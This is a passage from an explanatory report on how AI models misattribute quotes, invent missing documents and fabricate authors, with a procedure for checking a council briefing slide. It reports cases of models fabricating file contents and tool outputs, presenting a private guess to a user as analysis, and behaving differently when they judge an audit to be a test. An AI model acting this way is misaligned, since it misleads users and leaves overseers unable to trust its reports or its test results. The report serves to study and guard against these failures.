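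Models can confuse speakers even when the transcript identifies them, as Khairy and colleagues found with research transcripts. Failures of all kinds were more frequent in informal design meetings than in parliamentary sessions, where people take more orderly turns. Of 1,047 questions that had caused at least one model to fail, all five models in a later comparison failed 124, which suggests that some conversations are hard for any model to report. According to *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction*, part of the reason is that a summariser may describe people discussing the same topic in such general terms that the differences between them disappear. The researchers told their model to use more specific words and to credit an important opinion to the main person who expressed it, leaving out those who merely agreed.

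People and models also sometimes put a summary of someone's views inside quotation marks, as the Ars Technica article and Perplexity's "Key Quotes" showed. Models likely do this because they produce the words after an opening quotation mark in the same way as any other words. They can copy a sentence exactly, but nothing ensures that they will. No experiment described here isolates this cause, so it is a conjecture, but it follows closely from how the models work.

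### Familiar names and the default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) looked for the causes of invented answers inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a more readable substitute for part of the model, made of 30 million "features". Each feature becomes active for a particular kind of content that a person can often recognise, such as a word, a place or a type of question. The team traced how features affected one another in producing an answer, then tested their findings by turning features up or down in the original model.

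Researchers first tested Haiku with a name it did not recognise. Given only the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", Haiku continued with "pickleball". When they asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, as a user would, Haiku replied that it could find no record of an athlete called Michael Batkin. The researchers found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks the assistant something. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the refusal, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

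A familiar name can suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he did not write, so the error is strictly a misattribution rather than a fabrication. Haiku declined when asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. Some of the "known" features that were active for Jordan were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly, and none of the "known answer" features were active for Batson.

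| Question | Usual response | What the team changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Declines | Turned up "known" features | Names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Turned down "known answer" features | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" |
| Batson's paper | Declines | Turned up "known answer" features | Makes up an answer |
| Karpathy's paper | Names a paper by others | Turned down "known" features | Eventually declines |
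| Jordan's sport | Basketball | Turned up "unknown name" features | Does not decline |

The first four results support the explanation, but the last does not fit it. The four are stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the features and saw the answers change. However, the team had to push the features far beyond their normal strength to get clear effects, and concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

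The study built on *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando and colleagues, 2024), which used a related technique to find patterns that show whether a model recognises a film or an athlete. By strengthening these patterns, the researchers could make a chat model refuse questions about people it recognised, or invent answers about people it didn't. The patterns for unknown names also weakened the parts of the model that retrieve facts about a person.

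A model can recognise a name without having correct information about it. *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, a small follow-up posted on a forum, tested Google's Gemma model in several languages. In Arabic, the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, yet the author could still steer it through its recognition features.

### Follow-up experiments in 2026

Researchers later studied why a model that can detect an unfamiliar name doesn't always decline to answer. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked a small Gemma model 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 about real ones. From the fifth of its 26 layers onwards, the model's internal activity separated the two groups of questions perfectly. The researchers then tried to use this signal to make the model refuse. One version of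 the signal reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40%. Another version, which detected invented names just as well, increased them.

The signal that detects an invented name was almost unrelated to the signal that produces a refusal. The researchers think a mechanism that copies the name from the question into the answer overrides the detection signal. When they mixed the two signals, the model refused 73% of questions with obviously invented names and 60% of those with plausible ones, such as the "Treaty of Valmora". It wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real things.

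Galeone and colleagues also amplified a single feature for unfamiliar names by a factor of up to 50, but the model refused no more often. This is hard to reconcile with Ferrando and colleagues' success with the same family of models. The difference may come from where each team intervened, because Galeone's team used a feature in layer 22, near the end of the model, while Ferrando's team found recognition strongest around layer 9.

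Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested ten models in situations closer to that of a briefing tool. They used unanswerable questions. Some had no known answer, and others came with a passage that did not contain the answer or a set of documents missing a necessary one. Just before each model produced its first word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to start an answer with its strongest tendency to start an abstention. In 97.6% of cases, this comparison predicted whether the model would answer or abstain.

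On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions. The components that favoured answering were mostly in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. When the researchers strengthened the abstaining components by up to three times, the models became more cautious across the board. The rate of unsupported answers fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but wrongful refusals of answerable questions, already far too common at 32.0%, rose to 41.5%.

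Removing the components that favoured answering unexpectedly made the models answer more often, apparently because those components also help to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The picture of an early push to answer and a late brake is therefore too simple. The models in the main experiments were also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the commercial assistants that officials use may work differently.

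### Where theory and measurement meet

The experiments fit the statistical argument about how the two stages of training differ. Kalai and colleagues would expect Haiku's pickleball answer from pretraining, and its refusal to answer the same question as an assistant shows that later training can add the missing "I don't know". The experiments also support OpenAI's claim that invention is not inevitable, because the models often had a usable signal that they lacked the answer but answered anyway.

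The two accounts seem to disagree about who is most at risk. If rare facts cause the most errors, a model should do worse on Batson's papers than on Karpathy's, which more people discuss. But Haiku declined to name a paper by Batson and got Karpathy's wrong. Both accounts could be right if training models to abstain removes many errors about obscure people but leaves those about people whose names are familiar and whose work is less so. Katherine Keyes and Lisa Burton Crawford, both established academics, would fit this description. However, nobody has published which model, if any, invented the works falsely credited to them, and an obscure victim would have been less likely to make the news.

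The experiments do not test the claim about scoring. That would require looking inside two copies of a model, one trained with penalties for errors and one without. Galeone and colleagues did compare a Gemma model before and after its training as an assistant, and found the same near-zero relation between detecting an invented name and refusing to answer. The gap therefore goes back to pretraining, so it is hard to blame on test scores. But the researchers warn that this relation does not predict how easily a model can be steered, so the finding is only weak evidence against the scoring argument.

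Neither account explains attribution drift, in which a summary starts from a real remark and changes it, for example by turning a question into an objection. The Haiku experiments and the tests with missing documents examine whether a model answers or declines. The choice to abstain also comes at a different point in a slide deck. Nguyen and colleagues measured it before the first word of a response, but a slide's first word is usually part of its title. The choice that matters for Priya Nair comes later, when the model has written "Objections" and starts a new line.

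A model that behaved like Haiku would probably decline a direct question about her opinions if it had never come across her name. In the bus-lane example, however, the officer supplied minutes that include her name. Lindsey and colleagues tested names that the model had or had not learned in training, so their results don't show whether a name in the supplied documents would count as familiar and weaken the refusal.

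## Controlled tests of misattribution

In a controlled test, researchers know the right answer in advance and can change one condition at a time, such as how well known an author is or whether a letter is attached. This makes causes easier to isolate than in the audits of news assistants, where questions, sources and products all varied together. But the tasks can be very different from office work. How different depends mostly on whether the model had to work from its own memory, a set of documents, a file that never arrived, or a claim backed by somebody's authority.

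### Naming authors from memory

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models without web access (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) the title and year of a scientific paper and asked who wrote it. The 9,108 papers came from eight fields and had anywhere from two citations or fewer to more than 4,096. The team used citations as a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text, which the companies don't publish. Highly cited papers did appear more often in two large public collections of such text.

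The main score counts wrong names and missing names together. If a model gets M authors right, adds H wrong ones and leaves out U real ones, then:

error rate = (H + U) / (M + H + U)

Suppose a paper has three authors and a model names two of them plus someone who didn't write it. M is 2, and H and U are both 1, so the error rate is 2/4, or 50%.

For papers with at most two citations, the error rate was above 98% in all three models. For the most cited papers, it was 36% for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17% for Claude. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third, after allowing for field, year, title length and number of authors. Papers with at most two citations made up 37% of the 1.92 million from which the team drew its sample.

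These figures don't show how often an assistant would name false authors without being asked, because the prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline. Claude 3.5 Haiku, which could decline, did so for the less famous of two researchers and gave a wrong answer for the more famous one. Obscurity probably makes a model's guesses worse, but it may also make the model less likely to guess when it has the choice.

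Zhong and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same papers as a multiple-choice test, with the real list of authors beside three false ones. Even for the least cited papers, it scored 79% after correction for guessing. The team concludes that the model often has the information but can't retrieve it unaided. The model did about as well when each false list differed from the true one by a single name. That version may be easier than it sounds, because if each false list replaces a different author, the correct names appear most often. Using a real collaborator of the first author as the false name made the test harder, though the model still did far better than chance.

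The models also added authors. For papers with a single author, they gave 2.5 names on average, and 2.3 of those were wrong. The prompt asked for names separated by commas, which may have encouraged the models to give more than one, much as three empty bullet points under "Objections" might encourage a model to fill all three.

Newer models answer more questions correctly, but they don't always make fewer false statements. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), reports results on hard factual questions that models answered without searching. Mythos Preview got 60.1% right, against about 41% for the earlier Opus 4.6. It gave an unsure answer to 12.9% and a wrong answer to the other 27%. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 was more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but also stated slightly more false facts. Both can happen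 if a model answers "I'm not sure" less often.

### Crediting quotations

In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who said or wrote various quotations, to test whether models credit some groups of authors more reliably than others. Since models do better with famous authors, the researchers matched authors across groups by the number of Google results for their names. They divided one set of 7,964 quotations equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. They divided another set of 7,656 among Asian, Black, Latino and white authors.

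When the researchers simply asked for the author, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were right about 25 to 27% of the time on the first set and 21 to 23% on the second. Several other models, including Llama-4 Maverick, scored under 10%. These scores don't distinguish a wrong name from no name, so they aren't rates of false attribution. In both leading models, accuracy was about ten percentage points higher for white men than for any other group. In nine of the 11 models, accuracy was at least twice as high for white authors as for Asian or Latino authors.

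In a second task, the researchers asked for the context in which a quotation was written and limited the answer to one sentence. GPT-5.1 named no author for 47% of quotations by white men and 64% of those by Black women. Berman and colleagues acknowledge that these omissions were not necessarily errors, since the prompt didn't ask for a name, but they are concerned that the omissions were uneven. A slide also has room for only a sentence or so, and a model with this tendency could name one resident and refer to another only as "a member of the public".

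Supplying the source helped a great deal. The researchers repeated the context task with five quotations and their authors added to the prompt, always including the quotation being tested. On the first set, GPT-5.1 failed to name the right author about 4% of the time, with little difference between groups. Llama-4 Maverick still failed on 15% of quotations by white men and 26% of those by Black women. On the second set, even GPT-5.1 failed on 12% of quotations by Asian authors, compared with 4% for white authors.

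Matching authors by fame has two weaknesses. It does not account for how famous each quotation is, and a model is more likely to recognise a sentence that appears on thousands of web pages. It also relies on Google results, which overstate an author's fame when many people share the name. If shared names are more common in one group, that group's authors would be less famous than the matching suggests. Neither weakness easily explains the gaps that remained when the prompt included the right name.

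### Working from supplied documents

In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested tasks much closer to writing a briefing. They gathered 300 documents on the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States, nearly all news articles and legal papers. They then gave three tools five requests, ranging from a broad question about the main arguments for a ban to a list of the arguments in one Supreme Court case, with testimonies and page numbers. They repeated each request with 10, 100 and 300 documents, but ChatGPT could take at most 100.

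One of the researchers then went through the 40 answers sentence by sentence. Twelve of them (30%) contained at least one hallucination.

| Tool, summer 2025 | Answers with a hallucination | Average number in a faulty answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 40% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 4 |
| NotebookLM | 13% | 3 |

NotebookLM, a Google tool, may have done better because it cites the user's documents. But its 13% is two answers out of 15, so the gap could be due to chance. The other two rates are also uncertain because the methods section lists 10 answers for ChatGPT and 15 for Gemini, while the results section reverses these totals. Both rates are still 40% if the results section only swapped the tools' names, but if it swapped only the totals, the rates are 60% for ChatGPT and 27% for Gemini.

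Most of the errors Hagar and colleagues found were overinterpretation. For example, the tools described an article as "written for a general audience" when nothing in the text supported this. But several errors included fabricated quotations, and ChatGPT presented the possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, an idea that was nowhere in the document it cited. Their conclusion that the models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations" is therefore a little too strong.

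The other common fault was attribution drift. A senator had given an opinion at a hearing, and an answer presented it as an undisputed statement about TikTok's dangers. Invented wording makes the steps easier to see:

- In the record: "Senator A told the hearing that TikTok is a threat."
- Partly drifted: "TikTok is seen as a threat."
- Fully drifted: "TikTok is a threat."

The middle version sounds careful, and the tools did use the phrase "is seen as", but it leaves out who sees TikTok that way. The last version gives readers no reason to think that anyone disagrees.

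The senator lost credit for a real opinion, while Ana Ruiz was credited with one she had never expressed. Both changes happen in paraphrase, the largest source of failures in Khairy and colleagues' tests on meetings.

The request for "the most dominant arguments for banning TikTok" is fairly similar to a slide headed "Objections". But the documents were full of such arguments, so the test couldn't show whether a tool would invent arguments if it found none. The broad version of the request asked only what the arguments were, so an answer didn't have to name anybody.

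### When the document is missing

Priya Nair's letter doesn't exist, so the most relevant tests are those in which a model has to deal with something that isn't there. The oldest figures are second-hand and come from tests with missing images. OpenAI's GPT-5 answered confidently about those images far less often than the earlier o3 did.

Anthropic's version of the test for Mythos Preview used 500 prompts with a missing attachment or an unfilled placeholder, and another 500 that called for a tool the model didn't have, such as a database. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the model avoided inventing the missing material in 93.8% of the first group. The best earlier result was 80.8%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6.

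On the prompts that needed a missing tool, Mythos Preview failed 15.2% of the time and Opus 4.6 failed 74% of the time. Earlier models often made up both a command and its result, and presented them as real. If an officer had asked such a model to search the council's correspondence for objections, it could have returned a list without running a search.

More recent evidence from Anthropic is mixed. In June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. A month later, it ran about 3,200 simulated sessions in which one model probed Opus 5 and another scored its behaviour. Opus 5 scored slightly worse than the comparison models on inventing or materially misrepresenting the contents of files, the output of tools or the user's earlier messages, though the difference could be due to chance. Its scores for deceiving users and leaving out important facts improved.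 The scores are averages on a scale up to ten, so they can't be converted into a percentage of invented documents.

A review of Opus 5's training also found some cases in which the model fabricated the contents of a file, or made up a missing input instead of pointing out the gap. In a related example, the model was solving a visual puzzle about folding a cube. It decided in its private reasoning to go with B "without clearer net", but presented this guess to the user as analysis, saying that only one option kept the diagonals consistent at the shared edges. A model could treat a badly scanned letter the same way.

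Models may also behave better in tests than at work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which reports that in 43% of the transcripts from its behavioural audit, the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a real choice. The figure for Opus 5 was 32%. cheema notes that Anthropic says little about how this changes the model's behaviour, or by how much. A prompt that says "see attached" with nothing attached is easy to recognise as a test, so the low rates of invention could somewhat understate how often models invent things at work.

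In *Refusing the Impossible*, independent researchers Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) tested a similar situation in programming. They gave 17 open-weight models 270 requests that nobody could fulfil. Some called for something mathematically impossible, while others named a software package that doesn't exist. The models produced ungrounded code 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time.

Larger models failed on 32% of impossible requests, compared with 84% for the smallest models. The gap was smaller for requests involving plausible things that don't exist, at 61% and 88%. Logic alone can show that a task is impossible, but a made-up package name looks just like a real one, and the only way to tell is to look it up. The same is true of a letter from a named resident, because nothing about "the letter from Priya Nair" sounds wrong.

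MiniMax-M3 had the lowest failure rate in the study, but when asked how to use a non-existent package called @secure-io/sanitize, it credited the package to Microsoft and gave instructions for installing it. A developer might well check an unknown package, but has much less reason to check one credited to Microsoft.

The models also invented things 21 percentage points more often in response to requests phrased as routine work, such as a task for internal documentation, than to requests phrased as questions. Dasu and colleagues gave each request only one phrasing, chosen more or less at random, so the comparison is between different requests and the exact gap is uncertain. Still, asking a model to "Prepare the slide on Nair's letter" may be riskier than asking "Did Nair send a letter?" The models caught 86% of misspelled package names but made up code for 94% of fictional names that were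 spelled correctly. They wrongly refused only one of the 1,547 requests they could fulfil.

### The effect of a cited authority

A letter to a council may support a claim with "according to a study" or "according to the Chamber of Trade", and that attribution can be false even if the letter is real. Two benchmarks measure how such attributions affect the way a model handles the claim.

The earlier test, *Visualizing and Benchmarking LLM Factual Hallucination Tendencies* (Mao, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025), used only false claims. Adding a randomly chosen citation raised the hallucination rate from 62% to 78% in Falcon-7B, from 35% to 53% in Mistral 7B and from 24% to 64% in GPT-4o-mini. All three models are now old.

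Another model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers. It couldn't look anything up, so Mao and colleagues told it to judge the claim and not the citation. A test about false citations could therefore pass a false attribution if the claim seemed right. For example, Mistral 7B wrote that The Wall Street Journal reports that the Golden State Warriors play only in California. The newspaper had published no such article, but GPT-4.1 accepted the answer on the grounds that the basketball team plays its home games there.

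Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, extended the idea to true claims and real citations. Their benchmark, AuthorityBench, has 220,564 prompts on general knowledge, science, law and medicine. It combines true and false claims with real and fabricated citations, and also presents each claim without a citation for comparison.

A fabricated citation next to a true claim made every model worse:

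| Model | Error rate on true claims with a fabricated citation | Change from no citation, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.1% | +15.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.8% | +22.3 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 40.6% | +3.8 |
| GPT 5.4 mini | 37.3% | +19.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 24.1% | +3.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 22.7% | +10.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 16.3% | +3.2 |

The results were different for false claims. A fabricated citation lowered the error rates of three models, by 13.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, 6.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and an amount in between for GPT 5.4 mini. It raised the error rates of both Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini by at most 4.6 points, and made almost no difference to DeepSeek V3.2.

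Khurana and colleagues suggest that three models improved because a citation led them to check the claim more closely. Closer checking should also reduce errors on true claims, but these models had the largest increases in error on true claims. A simpler explanation is that a doubtful citation made them more likely to reject the claim, which would reduce errors on false claims and increase them on true ones without any improvement in judgement.

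This explanation doesn't account for why real citations also raised the error rate on true claims in six of the seven models, though the general-knowledge part of that result is weak because its "real" citations came from other subjects. It also doesn't fit Gemma 4 31B, which got worse on both true and false claims.

The source's prestige hardly mattered, as an invented article in a minor journal had about the same effect as one in *Nature*. The region an author's surname suggested made no meaningful difference either. This is compatible with the gaps that Berman and colleagues found, because judging a claim is a different task from naming or omitting its author. Putting the source first, as in "According to Smith", was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models. Giving only an author and a year was the safest format for six.

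These results matter most for briefings when an officer asks a model whether a letter's claims are right. A model that only summarises letters doesn't need to decide whether Hale's source is sound, as long as it reports that Hale made the claim and cited the source.

### What improves, and what nobody has tested

Models have improved most clearly at not inventing the contents of a missing file, although the Opus 5 result suggests that progress may have slowed. Their recall of facts is improving too. Plausible inventions are more persistent, at least in the models with downloadable weights that Dasu and colleagues tested. Errors about obscure authors are also more persistent when a model has to answer. It is unknown whether attribution drift is improving. Hagar and colleagues tested tools from the summer of 2025, and a fair comparison would require testing current models with the same documents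 and requests.

Imagining each test with the bus-lane papers shows how closely it resembles the officer's task.

| Test | Equivalent with the bus-lane papers | Main difference from the officer's task |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | "Who wrote the letter about loading times?" with no papers attached | The officer supplies papers, and the model can decline |
| Berman and colleagues | A sentence from Hale's letter and a question about its context | The name may be optional |
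| Hagar and colleagues | All the papers and a request for the main arguments against the lane | The papers are full of arguments |
| *Honesty & Hallucinations* | "Summarise the attached letter from Priya Nair" with nothing attached | The whole document is missing, not one person's view |
| Dasu and colleagues | "Make a slide about the Nair letter" | The request itself contains the invention |
| Khurana and colleagues | "According to the Chamber of Trade, the lane is 400 metres long" | The model judges a claim instead of reporting who made it |

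None of the tests here involved asking a model for objections by named people. Belem and colleagues came closer than most by asking for summaries on a subtopic missing from the documents, but the content the models invented didn't have to be anyone's opinion.

An experiment that did so could use constructed papers, so that the researchers would know exactly what everyone had said. Each set might contain minutes, letters and emails involving ten residents. Their roles would vary:

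- Some object in writing.
- Some support the scheme on a condition.
- Some ask a question without giving a view.
- Some describe a change that would make them object.
- Some appear only in the attendance list, as present or absent.

The researchers would give a model the same papers several times, asking in turn for a slide headed "Objections", a slide headed "Views expressed" and a summary with no headings. In half of the requests, they would tell the model that it may leave a section empty. Some sets of papers would contain no objections, because a heading is most likely to lead a model to invent one when there are none to report.

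For each resident, a marker who didn't know which heading the model had received would record whether the slide was right, invented a position, attributed someone else's position to the resident, or presented a question as an objection. The marker would also count real objections that the slide left out, because otherwise a model that always wrote "None received" would get a perfect score.

Two further changes would help explain the errors. The same question about loading bays could come from a shopkeeper in one set and a highways officer in another, which would show whether the model attributes unstated views to people based on their jobs. Human officers could also summarise some of the sets, since nobody knows how often people make these mistakes under the same conditions.

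The researchers would need about 435 residents for each heading, or 44 sets of papers, to have a good chance of telling a 5% error rate under one heading from a 10% rate under another. That assumes the errors are independent. In the TikTok test, several errors came in the same answer, so the real number would be higher.

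## Tracing an attribution to its source by hand

In an experiment with constructed papers, the researchers know what every resident said. An officer with a real slide has to find that out from the documents, one attribution at a time. A short briefing needs no special software:

1. List every sentence that credits a person or body with something. Include headings, since a name under "Objections" is an attribution even without a verb.
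2. Split each attribution into speaker, act, content, date and document. The act is what the person supposedly did, such as asking, writing or objecting.
3. Find the document itself, not another summary of it.
4. Find the passage, and read what comes before and after it.
5. Compare each part of the claim with the passage, including its strength and any conditions.
6. Ask the person if no source turns up or if a mistake would be costly.
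7. Copy the passage next to the claim, with the document's name, date and page.

### The four bus-lane claims

Splitting up the claims on the bus-lane slide shows how little they give a checker to work with.

| Claim | Speaker | Act | Content | Date | Document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Ruiz objects to the lane | Ruiz | Objected | Against the lane | None | None |
| Priya Nair wrote to oppose the lane | Nair | Wrote | Against the lane | None | A letter or email, not identified |
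| Tom Hale said, "The lane will kill the high street" | Hale | Said | Those exact words | None | None |
| Tom Hale supports the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m. | Hale | Gave a view | Support, with one condition | None | None |

Without dates or documents to go on, the officer has to look for all three names in all three papers. "Said" could mean at the meeting or in a letter, so checking Hale's sentence means searching both the minutes and what he wrote.

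| Claim | What the papers contain | Verdict | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruiz objects | A question about loading bays, in the minutes | A question, not an objection | Move to "Questions": "Ana Ruiz asked about loading bays" |
| Nair wrote | No letter or email from her; the minutes list her as absent | No such letter in the papers | Delete, and search the council's other files |
| Hale's quotation | No such sentence in his letter or the minutes | Words not in the source | Delete the whole sentence, not just the quotation marks |
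| Hale's support | Support for the lane if vans may load before 10 a.m., in his letter | Supported | Keep the wording, but move it to "Views expressed" and cite the letter |

The last claim is worded correctly but still needs a correction, because it appears under "Objections", where a hurried reader could take Hale for an opponent. The officer could replace the false quotation with a paraphrase of Hale's letter, but the slide already has an accurate one.

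After these corrections, nothing is left under "Objections", so the officer can safely write "None in the papers supplied". "None received" is a much broader claim, because it covers letters the officer may never have seen.

### Reading the passage

Even a careful summary can't replace the original document. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1392* covers the false quotations in Ars Technica and notes that an author "reportedly" explained them as an AI paraphrase. That wording is reasonable for a database, but anyone who wants to quote the explanation needs Benj Edwards's own statement.

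Finding the right document isn't enough either, because a summary may leave out a condition stated in the next sentence or in another part of the same sentence. Fang, Xu and colleagues give an example in *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026). A short letter published in 1980 reported that addiction was rare among hospital patients who received narcotics and had no history of addiction. It has been cited more than 1,700 times, often as evidence that opioids are not addictive. A 2017 study found that fewer than 20% of the citations mentioned that the letter was only about hospital patients. The letter is real and has a relevant passage, so a check that the source exists would pass all of these citations, just as it would pass "Tom Hale supports the lane".

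The strength of a claim is harder to compare than names or numbers. Several versions lie between "asked about loading bays" and "objects to the lane", such as "is concerned about loading" and "would object if the bays went". A useful test is whether someone who had read only the minutes would have to accept the line on the slide. That reader would not have to accept that Ruiz objects, since people who like a scheme also ask questions about it.

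*One note in three* (2026), a study of medical notes drafted by AI, gives some indirect evidence of this difficulty. A panel of AI models reviewed suspected errors and confirmed 32.2% of those that involved a wrong dose or measurement. It confirmed suspected omissions, misplaced text and overstated certainty a fifth to a seventh as often. More of those suspicions may have been mistaken, but checking them also required a judgement about what the note should have contained. Human checkers may have the same trouble, although the study did not test them.

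### When the search finds nothing

Nair's letter is not among the papers the officer gave the assistant, so the claim had no basis in them and has to come off the slide. Nair may still have written to the town. Her letter could be in a councillor's inbox or under a misspelt name, or the council could have filed it with the wrong scheme, as North Somerset did with two real objections.

A failed search proves that a document doesn't exist only if it covers every place the document could be. That is possible for a small set of documents, such as the single issue of Columbia Journalism Review that Peter Vandermeersch claimed to quote eight people from, which the magazine could check in full. But nobody can check everything a person has said in public, so one of the eight, a writer, could deny the words only "as far as I can tell".

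A failed search is still evidence, and its weight depends on how good the search was. Suppose the officer starts out thinking there is an even chance that Nair wrote, and that a search of the council's files would find a real letter nine times out of ten. If the search finds nothing, the chance that she wrote falls from 50% to about 9%:

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.09

If the search would find only seven real letters in ten, the chance is still 23%. People did about as well as that search in an experiment that Fang and colleagues cite. Given a piece of scientific text, they identified the paper it referred to 69.7% of the time. A council's files are much smaller than the scientific literature, but they are often less well indexed.

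A town can make its searches more conclusive by numbering every response to a consultation as it arrives and closing the list on a fixed date. The officer can then check the whole list for Nair's name. A letter that never reached the person keeping the list would still be missing from it.

Some opinions leave no record. If Nair told a councillor at the bus stop that she hated the plan, no search of the files would find it. "Priya Nair opposes the lane" would then be true but impossible to trace. "Priya Nair wrote to oppose the lane" would still be false, because she didn't write.

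The officer can delete the claim without settling any of this, since a briefing shouldn't credit Nair with a letter nobody can produce. The officer would need much more evidence to tell the committee that the AI invented the letter, or that Nair has no objection. The wider search is still worth doing, because a real written objection could oblige the town to hold a public inquiry.

### Asking the person

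The officer could ring Nair and ask "Did you write to us about the bus lane?" rather than "You're against the bus lane, aren't you?", which invites her to agree. She may reply that she never wrote but does oppose the lane. That would be a new statement, dated to the call, and the slide's claim about a letter would still be wrong. The officer should record it as a phone call and tell her how to object in writing, and by when.

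People can be unsure about their own words. One person misquoted in Steven Rosenbaum's book told The New York Times (2026) that the sentence would be acceptable as a description of their work, without the quotation marks, but that they had "never, to my knowledge, used that phrase". The officer should therefore ask separately whether the person said the words and whether they hold the view. Otherwise, a person who agrees with an invented quotation might confirm it.

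Someone may also deny a remark they regret, or remember making a point more forcefully than they did. A recording, or minutes written soon after the meeting, is therefore better evidence of what Ruiz said there than her later account, though she is the better authority on what she thinks now. If she tells the officer she does object, the slide can include both the question at the meeting and the later objection, each with its date.

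Asking everyone is practical for three residents but not for sixty. It makes the most sense when the records conflict, or when one person's position could change what the town has to do. A text message can be enough when the writer already has the exact words to show, as Rosenbaum did with Kara Swisher.

### What published rules require

Newsroom rules tend to state the required result and leave the method to the journalist. Ars Technica requires that direct quotations "always reflect what a source actually said". Oregon Public Broadcasting's *Core principles* rules out publishing AI-generated information without human fact-checking. Neither rule explicitly requires the checker to open the original, so a journalist who compared a quotation with another news report could believe they had followed both.

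The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, describes a more specific method. GAO's *Report Content* describes an accurate audit report as one whose key facts, figures and findings a reader can trace to the evidence. As one way to achieve accuracy, it suggests but does not require "referencing", in which an experienced auditor who is independent of the audit checks the report's facts, figures and dates. The wording seems to predate GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), which apply to performance audits that began on or after 15 December 2025.

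A town can do the same by giving the slide and the recorded passages to a colleague who didn't prepare the slide. The colleague should open the source documents too, because a copied passage may lack the sentence that changes its meaning. This check has to come after the last edit, because editing can introduce errors into a correct quotation.

The orthopaedics journal has the strictest practice of the cases so far. Its editors ask anyone who submits a suspicious letter for a verifiable quotation from each source. Under the same rule, a drafter could not put a resident's name on a briefing slide without first pasting in the passage that justifies it. The drafter would then have had to look for Nair's letter before the committee saw her name.

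### How often people open the source

Adding a reference to every claim would make checking easier, but it may also make readers feel they needn't check. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask their own questions on a website that ran on ChatGPT and rate how much they trusted each answer. Some participants saw answers with no citations, and others saw one or five links per answer. The researchers found these links by running a web search on the finished answer, which made them post-hoc citations. For some participants, they replaced the links with random ones from other people's questions.

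Participants trusted answers with citations more. The researchers reported that this held even for random citations, although relevant ones increased trust more. Participants trusted answers with five links no more than answers with one. They checked links on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and the researchers counted even hovering over a link to see its address as a check. Fewer than half of the people who saw citations (83 of 197) checked any.

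People who checked a link tended to trust the answer less. Checking may have reduced their trust, but people who already doubted an answer also had more reason to check it. Participants lost nothing if an answer was wrong, so an officer preparing papers for a committee might well check more.

Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy seem to check few of its references. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems, without mentioning the references. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references on every system. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, and students hovered over about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Twelve students are too few for precise rates, and some may have already known the answers.

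People describe themselves as more careful than this. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said they always verified a model's output, 51% said they did so selectively and 11% said they never did. These were different people doing different tasks, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone exaggerated. But a manager who wants to know whether staff check their slides would learn more from the recorded passages than from asking the staff.

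Specialists skip checks too. In the *GhostCite* survey (2026), 39 of 94 researchers copied reference details into their papers without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers did not check references thoroughly. When they came across a suspicious reference, 44.4% of respondents ignored it or looked into it without telling anyone.

Fang and colleagues interviewed 12 reviewers to find out why. The reviewers lacked time, didn't know the field well enough, or thought checking was the author's job. They focused on the citations that mattered most to a paper's argument and skipped background ones that sounded reasonable. Only one of six conferences told reviewers in its guidelines to look up citations, and none explained how to judge whether a source supports a claim.

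The officer should decide which claims to check by considering what would happen if they were wrong. Choosing by plausibility is risky for a briefing because false claims can sound reasonable, as all three on the bus-lane slide do.

### How well people check

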